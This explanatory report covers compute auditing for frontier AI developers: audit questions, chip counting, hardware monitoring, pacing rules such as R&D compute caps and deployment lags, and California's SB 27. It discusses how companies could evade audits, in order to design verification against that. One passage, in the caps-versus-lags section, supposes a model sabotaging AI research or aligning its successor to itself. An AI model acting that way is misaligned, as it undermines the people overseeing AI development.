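# Compute Auditing for Frontier AI: What It Can Detect and How Long It Can Be Relied On

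## What a compute audit is and why compute is counted

A compute audit is an outside check on how many AI chips a company has and how it used them. It lets outsiders, such as a regulator or a foreign government, judge whether the company is keeping to a limit on how it develops AI. "Compute" means the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. The audits concern frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

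Engineers measure compute in two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, Nvidia's kind of chip, but people in the field use the word loosely for Google's and Amazon's AI chips too.) Getting from one unit to the other takes an assumption. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running day and night for thirty days, use 7.2 million GPU-hours. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. If a run gets 40% of that in practice, the month's total is

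10,000 chips × 2,592,000 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 30% efficiency, the same chips perform a quarter less computation in a month than at 40%. An outsider can count chips and hours much more easily than they can measure efficiency, which is a good reason to record compute in GPU-hours.

Developers use those hours mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and continues with later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Experiments are trial runs that help researchers find out what is worth doing at full scale. The cost of the final run does not include them, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, had to work out the two sums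 separately when it studied the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market filings. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, either for customers or for the company's own staff and systems.

The same chips can do all of this. The ten thousand H100s above could spend one week on a single pretraining run, the next on a hundred experiments of a hundred chips each, and a third answering customers' questions. A visitor counting machines would get the same number every week. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this for a whole company. With the same chips, the company cuts the share of its compute going to capabilities R&D, the paper's term for work that makes models more capable, from 66% to 20%. After the change, 51% goes to serving customers.

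### Why chips are the thing to count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why compute is better to audit than electricity, data or algorithms, which an auditor could also track in principle. A large cluster of AI chips fills a building and has few uses besides AI. Electricity has countless other uses, so accounting for all of it would mean inspecting many activities that have nothing to do with AI. Data and algorithms take up hardly any physical space.

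The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives further reasons to count compute. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. Chips can't be copied like files, so a government can withhold them as well as count them. And TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so an auditor has few places to ask how many exist.

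The board also considers it an advantage that few companies have the compute to develop frontier AI. Few do, but other firms use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. Chip production is therefore far more concentrated than chip use. An audit of the leading developers would not cover most of the world's AI chips, which are held by firms that might rent them out.

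Counting chips also has a lower limit. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because it is hard to tell a small violation from noise using sampling and approximation. The scheme would miss a model trained on a few dozen chips. It would also miss a copy of a finished model, since running the model takes much less hardware than training it did.

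### The three questions

Every compute audit starts with a declaration, in which the company reports its chips and what it used them for. If a developer declares 100,000 chips, for example, they provide 72 million GPU-hours over thirty days. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of a declaration into parts, three of which concern the company's records.

- **Are the declared uses reported truly?** If the company enters 36 million hours as customer service, some of those hours may really have gone to training.
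- **Are there undeclared uses of the declared chips?** If the entries add up to 65 million hours, the other 7 million need an explanation. Chips do break down and stand idle, but on paper an unrecorded job looks just like an idle machine.
- **Are there undeclared chips?** The company may own or rent a cluster that appears nowhere in the declaration. Every entry in the books can then be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

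Baker and colleagues also list checking whether the truthfully declared work is allowed. A company might openly declare a training run that breaks the rule and hope nobody notices. What the auditor must look for depends on the rule.

An auditor should focus on whichever of the three questions it is least able to answer, because a company that wants to cheat and can choose any method will pick the one least likely to be caught. If an audit would catch misreported uses 90% of the time, unrecorded uses 80% of the time and hidden chips 30% of the time, its chance of catching such a company is about 30%, and better record checks will not raise it. Baker and colleagues note an exception: a company could commit a small violation of each kind, none large enough to stand out, that together add up to a large one. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the limit for each check at half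 of what the rule as a whole allows.

### Rough audits and verification hardware

In a rough compute audit, auditors try to answer these questions with their ordinary tools: company records, site visits, interviews and sampling. They need no special verification hardware, and an error of several percent is acceptable. Dean and Larsen think a well-designed audit could hold the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue for that figure from a list of possible attacks and countermeasures, so it is more a design target than a measurement.

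The alternative is to monitor the chips with equipment. Baker and colleagues describe two forms. One uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot, for instance, is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could log the chip's activity for inspectors. The other attaches separate devices to the chips, such as taps on the data that passes between them or meters on their power use.

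Such instruments can be far more precise than any review of company records. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU while it sat idle, trained models and ran inference. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work (idling and inference) then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When Kimpson disguised training by alternating it with inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

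The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. Kimpson found that the monitor can miss hidden training if somebody tampers with that recording, so even a very good sensor needs a trustworthy person present when the operator sets the baseline. Monitoring a data centre with a hundred thousand GPUs is also much harder than monitoring one.

That distance is the main argument for rough audits. Baker and colleagues expect that companies and states could get around both kinds of hardware until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. The UN board expects sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and install widely. Some experts it cites think hardware for checks between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Human-led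 audits can start sooner, but the board says they require some access and some trust, and a company that is hiding something will try to limit both.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside checks on AI companies' safety and security claims, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception. A rough compute audit belongs towards the lower end. It can find errors, carelessness and clumsy cheating, and it makes elaborate cheating riskier because more people have to keep it secret.

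### Where the idea came from

Early proposals were more ambitious. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how governments could verify each other's compliance with rules on large training runs, using checks that could withstand even state hackers. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit started from the premise that training a dangerous model takes the same hardware as training a useful one and differs at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors had faced a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 addressed it through inspections.

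Shavit's scheme had three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run had produced those snapshots. And governments would track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. These parts correspond closely to the three questions above. But many chips already sold lacked the security features the scheme needed, and Shavit presented it as a set of open problems.

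The issue became more urgent in July 2026, when employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but were not calling for an immediate slowdown.

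They also left open what the tools would be. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, complained that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies, and recommended, among other things, that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators, who would be outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, modelled on the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed how the company divides its compute among the figures such evaluators would monitor.

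The proposal that combines these ideas came in November from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI of a given capability is developed. As a first step, Lifland suggests verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which companies regularly report how they divide their compute and outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland's central claim is that nearly every pacing rule needs VCAD, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a rule might require a company to wait before using a new model in its own research. The company could break that rule on any chips that nobody is watching, so the auditor has to know about all the chips. The same reasoning applies to any limit on what a company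 does with its chips, so one can accept it without wanting a slowdown.

### A promise that an audit could check

A test case came within weeks, on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked how anyone outside the company could tell a real pause from the normal gap between two training runs. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover. That may be right, but it relies on Anthropic's staff coming forward.

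An auditor could do better. The promise is easier to check than most because it concerns one very large job and a known stretch of weeks. The auditor would search the records for a job of pretraining size, test whether work entered as experiments or later-stage training was labelled correctly, ask about unexplained hours, and find out whether Anthropic had rented chips elsewhere. Power meters could not establish whether the company had truly meant to start in November, but planning documents from the autumn and interviews with the people who wrote them might, and a rough audit can use both.

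The records would also show what the chips were used for during the delay. That may matter more than the delay, because Anthropic did not stop its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the median effect of the six-week delay on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, but acknowledges that the model behind this estimate runs slightly low.

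## Choosing the rule to be audited and the error it can bear

Anthropic promised to delay one training run, so an auditor checking that promise would know roughly what to look for. A law that limits AI development has to cover every job on every chip, and how hard compliance is to check depends on what the law limits. Most current proposals use one of four rules.

| Rule | What it limits | What the auditor must establish |
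|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | The FLOP that go into any one model | The size of each large run, and that no other large run took place |
| Inference-only rule | All training and research | That every working chip was serving outside customers |
| R&D compute cap | The share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D | The company's total compute, and how much of it went to capabilities R&D |
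| Deployment lag | The use of new models in the company's own AI research | When each model's weights last changed, and which models did research work |

All four also require a full count of the company's chips.

### Training-compute thresholds

Only thresholds are already law. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's and New York's are 10²⁶ (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer. California's threshold comes from *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a transparency law that counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run. These laws don't forbid anyone to train a large model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a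 treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% efficiency would reach MIRI's limit in about three days, the EU's in a month and California's in nine and a half months. Because these thresholds are so far apart, a moderate measurement error rarely matters. If an auditor assumes 40% efficiency when the chips ran at 30%, the estimate will be a third too high. That could put a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP above the EU's threshold, but the estimate would still be far below 10²⁶. Missing a whole run is a much worse error, and an incomplete list of chips or jobs is enough to cause it.

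A bigger weakness of thresholds is that they limit only the size of each run. A company can train as many models just under the threshold as it likes, and it can keep running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", in which improvements accumulate while large runs await approval, and the company can apply them all at once when a regulator approves one. Rivals might steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland therefore wants rules that slow research as well as training.

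### Inference only

The bluntest way to do that is to stop both. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to use 100% of their compute on inference for outside customers. Any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle. The auditor would not have to decide what kind of research a job belongs to, and a single confirmed training job would prove a breach.

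The auditor would still have to check that the customers are genuine. An outside firm could use the company's model to generate training data and send the results back, or the company could save customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. It concedes that companies might generate a lot of data for later use, and that engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Allowing safety research would also be difficult, because the auditor would then have to distinguish it from capabilities research.

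California's legislature is considering some kind of AI ban. In *RTFB*, a reading of the state's newest AI bills, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, includes both a cap and a lag. California state senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. The bill's sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but also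 find a good deal wrong with it.

The bill covers any "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. The cap would limit frontier AI R&D, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents, to a set percentage of the developer's compute. The lag would apply for a set period after a model's weights last changed. During that period, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI R&D, or use its output to materially improve the developer's frontier architectures or training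 processes. Further training changes the weights, so it would presumably restart the lag.

The bill leaves both limits blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it would be. The limits could also change. Focal News reports that the California Office of Emergency Services would review them every quarter and, from July 2027, could restrict the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Before taking such steps, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary based on the senator's press release.

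Developers would have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and what their employees say in surveys, including how much AI speeds up their work. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, independent evaluators would verify these reports. But Lifland and colleagues point out that verification becomes mandatory only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the compute cap takes effect, and that the regulator has no auditing power of its own in the meantime. During those eighteen months, the state would therefore be enforcing the cap largely on the companies' own figures.

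Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through injunctions and civil fines. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, and the bill leaves that percentage blank too. If legislators set the percentage very low, one continuing violation would cost at most $365 million a year, which a company spending several billion on R&D might decide to pay.

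Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for smaller models. Both the cap and the lag apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with 100,000 H100s at 40% efficiency could train a model just under that threshold in less than three days. Because algorithms keep improving, a small model trained last week may be better than the larger, months-old models that the lag would leave available for research, so the developer could use the small one instead and lose very little. The exemption may also affect who is covered, since only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion. A developer that moved its research onto smaller models might escape the cap altogether. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also note that start-ups could do AI research with a big developer's newest model, free of both limits,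 and that the results might reach the developer.

All of this could change before a vote, and the legislative session does not begin in earnest until 4 January 2027. In Washington, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) appeared. The industry's reaction has been warmer than one might expect. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year earlier, lists several supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among the doubters, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon worries about limits set as a fraction of compute.

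### What counts as R&D, and as compute

A cap expressed as a fraction leaves many accounting decisions open. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards, meant to limit opportunities for gaming, avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, and keep the accounting consistent across companies and jurisdictions. The paper focuses on legal thresholds based on cost and compute, but a cap raises the same difficulties.

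In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, an imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and another 2% on serving customers in a way that also produces output it later trains on. Dean and Larsen count the 2% as research, which brings the research total to 66%. A company that was free to choose would call it customer service, and might then arrange for more of its training data to come from serving customers.

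A similar question is whether the total should include idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work. A company that uses 15% of all its compute for R&D meets a 15% cap. If the total excludes the idle 7%, the same R&D use comes to 16.1% and breaches the cap.

Safety work needs separate treatment. If tests for dangerous behaviour use up the same allowance as the experiments that improve the next model, a company short of R&D compute may well cut the tests. Dean and Larsen keep safeguards and safety research outside the cap. Much research serves both purposes, so they count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they don't think the exact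 wording matters much, provided a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else. That seems right for catching abuse, but an honest safety team whose work also makes models more useful would have to compete for compute with everything else under the cap.

SB 27 does poorly on consistency because it counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has identical chips and uses 20% of its GPU-hours for R&D and 80% for serving customers. The research jobs are small and awkward and reach 20% efficiency, while serving customers reaches 40%. R&D then makes up only 11% of the operations actually performed (0.04 out of 0.36), but 20% of the operations the chips could have performed. Under a 15% cap, the company passes by the first measure and fails by the second, and the nine-point gap is larger than the error Dean and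 Larsen hope to achieve for the whole audit. Lifland and colleagues add that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to influence the result, because they can also choose which chips to assign to research. Legislators could close most of the gap just by writing one method into the law.

A rule could also limit the total compute used for R&D instead of its share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on that total, with a progressive tax below it and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. A company that may use 15% of its compute for R&D can double its research by doubling its chips, and it gains by exaggerating how much compute it uses for everything else. Neither would help it under a fixed total. But somebody has to choose the total and keep revising it as chips improve, and a total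 that constrains the largest developer may not constrain a smaller one at all.

### How much error the rule can bear

Dean and Larsen propose capping research at 15% of a company's total compute. They think a good audit could measure that share to within roughly six percentage points, so a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. Without a cap, the company in their illustration would use 64%, so even a successful cheat would give up about two thirds of its research compute. A regulator who wanted to be sure of 15% could reject any reported figure above 9%, but that would hold honest companies to 9% because of the audit's error.

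The effect on progress is probably smaller than the effect on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If labour stays the same and R&D falls from 64% of compute to 15%, progress slows to about 52% of its former rate. If R&D falls only to 21%, progress slows to about 61%. If AI agents do nearly all the labour and the cap also covers the compute they run on, both inputs shrink together, and progress slows to about 23% and 33% of its former rate, respectively. In either case, a company that cheats by the full six points of the auditor's error gains about nine percentage points of its original speed. The exponents are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong for that error to undo most of the slowdown.

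Under an inference-only rule the same error is much more serious, because no training is permitted. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of a month's compute is 4.3 million GPU-hours. At 40% efficiency that yields about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's limit, and in seven weeks the hidden training would pass the EU's threshold. A company with a million H100-equivalents could pass it in five days. A hidden run of that size is less serious under the cap, which already permits runs that large. The smaller company could openly use 15% of its compute for a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP every month.

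A rough audit can still help enforce a ban, because interviews or a visit might expose a large run even if the totals don't. But the auditor would be looking for an event, and a reassuring set of percentages would be weak evidence that it hadn't happened.

A deployment lag is closer to a ban in this respect. Running a new model takes far less compute than training it, and its suggestions can improve experiments that run on all the company's other chips. A few percent of the company's compute, used to run a restricted model, could therefore undo much of the rule. The auditor has to check that no internal job uses a restricted model. Lifland points out that the auditor also has to check that the company isn't getting the same help through its own public service or from a competitor's model. Somebody then has to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. The AI Futures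 Project thinks this is feasible "with some iteration".

### Caps against lags

The case for lags is that they slow AI research more as AI contributes more to it, which is when their supporters most want the extra time. Under a lag, a company's researchers use an older model instead of its newest one. Suppose the newest model makes researchers 1.2 times as fast and a model from nine months ago makes them 1.1 times as fast. A nine-month lag then slows research by about 8%. If the newest model makes them ten times as fast and the older one three times, the lag slows research by 70%. With a fixed cap, by contrast, most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels, according to the AI Futures Project.

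That pattern might also make a lag easier to pass. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development would lose little by accepting one, because if they are right it will hardly bind. The AI Futures Project sees other advantages: a lag postpones the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself, and the public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking internal deployment rather than moving compute.

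A cap takes effect at once, even if AI is doing little of the research. How much that matters depends on why progress has been speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that AI's share falls below half after allowing for this. If Tadepalli is right, a lag, which restricts only the use of new models, would leave a major cause of the acceleration in place. The case for a lag is stronger if METR's figure is closer to the truth.

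Both sides assume that the rule should cut capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions this with a calibrated economic model in which a developer divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Where full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The model's results depend on how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows. If they held up, requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research would reduce the risk nearly as much as a cap.

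Such a minimum would be harder to audit, since a company could meet it with capabilities work labelled as safety work. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they count towards the minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that used the allowance to improve its models would then be sharing that research with its competitors. The group would start the minimum at about 5% of compute, low enough to tolerate if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked. It acknowledges that companies might keep their most relevant methods out of published research, which would make the safety work less useful.

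The policy's advocates rate the cap and the lag about equally. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, from late November, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps "similarly good or slightly better" and thought the best policy would combine the two, as SB 27 does. If one proved much more feasible politically, they would push for that one. Auditing gives a further reason to start with the cap. An auditor who is off by a few points can still tell whether a company has cut its research deeply, but may be unable to tell whether it kept its newest model out of that research entirely.

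## Counting the chips, declared and undeclared

Whichever rule legislators choose, the auditor first has to find out how many chips the company can use. Most of this is ordinary stocktaking, in which the auditor compares the company's list with suppliers' sales records, cloud providers' contracts and the machines in the buildings. Looking for chips that appear on nobody's list is harder.

### From invoices to racks

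A useful list includes each chip's model, serial number, location and owner, and the dates it arrived and left. The auditor matches purchases and leases to invoices and delivery notes, then asks the suppliers for their records of the same sales. A company could leave a shipment out of its own books, but it would have trouble removing the sale from Nvidia's records.

The Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed shows what this comparison can reveal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those GPUs reached China, but an auditor with both numbers would know to ask where the rest were.

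An auditor who checked only purchase records would miss nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, because cloud companies own virtually all of the compute these two developers run on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI notes that xAI was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of its chips, and it is now part of SpaceX. The auditor therefore also has to read the cloud contracts and ask each provider how many chips of each model it set aside for the developer, at which sites and between which dates. If a contract states only a price or a number of megawatts, someone has to work out the number of chips from that.

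Payments are a good cross-check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, gives the 2025 cost of 16 H100s as about $500,000. At that price, 10,000 of them cost about $300 million. A company could spread the cost over time by renting, but to keep a cluster of that size from its auditors, it would still have to hide a great deal of spending from its accountants.

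Inspectors then have to check the declarations in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors visiting data centres to count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips stay where they are. MIRI, in its *Summary* of that work, compares the visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and judges that they could begin almost immediately with current technology, provided the parties agree to let inspectors in.

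Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of opening every one. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If 1% of the servers on the list are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling from the list can't reveal undeclared servers, so inspectors also have to pick racks on the floor and check that their servers are listed.

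A count can also go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. In one case in Epoch AI's smuggling data, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still lists those chips as smuggled. Seals and cameras cover the weeks between visits. Inspectors know from a broken seal which racks to count again, though not what happened. They also need disposal records, because technicians at a large site replace failed chips all the time, and a chip that was sent elsewhere could easily be recorded as scrapped.

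An auditor can quickly check a site's declared chip count against its power capacity. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, or roughly a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A company that declares 60,000 H100s at a site with a 100 MW connection therefore has enough power for about 40,000 more, though it may just be planning to expand. The check is less reliable with newer chips, which do more computing per watt, so the auditor can't convert megawatts into computing capacity without knowing which chip models are installed.

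The last step is to convert the chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. In its smuggling data, 400 older A100s come to 126 H100-equivalents, while Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs, most of them newer B200s, come to about 111,000. A plain tally of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. The conversion still leaves out memory and how fast chips can exchange data, both of which matter greatly for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index that takes both into account.

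### What a site could have trained

Once the auditor has the count, the calculation used earlier for ten thousand H100s gives a ceiling on the training that any site could have done. As a formula:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the efficiency of the earlier examples. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the ceiling is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

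That is three times California's threshold, so the company could not argue that its site was too small to have trained a model above the threshold. It would have to explain what the chips were doing.

By the same formula, 16 H100s at 50% utilisation perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and would need 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set their registration limit at this size, so nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The registration limit is less effective at the treaty's lower threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, but an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² in about two weeks.

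The ceiling also depends on numerical precision. The 10¹⁵ figure is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers almost twice as fast. A developer that could train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation could get 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP out of the large site in 90 days, and the small cluster would need two years instead of four. To find a true ceiling, an auditor should assume the fastest format and the highest utilisation the company could plausibly achieve.

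Solving the formula for the number of chips gives the size of hidden site that an auditor would have to be able to find. At 40% utilisation, 16-bit training of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 H100s for 90 days, or 80 for a year. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten times as many, and reaching California's 10²⁶ takes a hundred times as many, which is 32,000 for 90 days or 8,000 for a year.

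### Looking for chips that nobody declared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check for forbidden training or data centres. Governments can use five of them without the other side's consent, three require access for inspectors, and two require special features in the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's size estimates cover two of these methods, overhead images and electricity data. How much the other methods can detect depends more on people, paperwork or hardware than on the size of the building.

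| Method | Smallest site it could find | When it could give warning |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing (satellites, aircraft, thermal images) | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | During construction or once the site is running |
| Whistleblowers | Any size, but small sites have few insiders | Whenever somebody comes forward |
| Energy monitoring | About 10,000 H100-equivalents, with many false leads | After the site starts drawing power |
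| Customs data | No fixed size; the import has to look unusual | When chips cross a border |
| Financial intelligence | No fixed size; the payment has to look unusual | Around the time of purchase |
| Data centre inspections | Any size, at a known address | During the visit |
| Chip factory inspections | None directly; they count new chips at the source | Before the chips ship |
| AI developer inspections | Any size, if staff or documents reveal it | Within a round of interviews and document checks |
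| Chip location tracking | A single chip that has the feature | Continuously, once secure versions exist |
| Chip-based reporting | A single chip that has the feature | During forbidden use, once secure versions exist |

The 10,000 figure for satellites is based on cooling equipment. A site of that size gives off about 10 MW of heat, and its operator will usually install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it is unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container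 and has no distinctive appearance.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this with a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single analysis with only four small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think concealing the larger size would be difficult. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about thermal imaging, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask even if the building is out of sight.

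Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre's demand is high and barely changes between day and night, which distinguishes it from an office block. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines look much the same on a meter. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. The number of candidates also grows quickly as the search moves to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, investigators would also have to distinguish a hidden site from millions of ordinary commercial customers. They would normally need the utility's cooperation to get the records.

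A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s to finish in 90 days, and satellite images and power meters have a good chance of finding a site that large. If the operator can wait a year, the run needs only 8,000, which is below the size at which satellites are dependable. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP or less needs too few chips for either method to be much use, so the search has to rely on paperwork and people.

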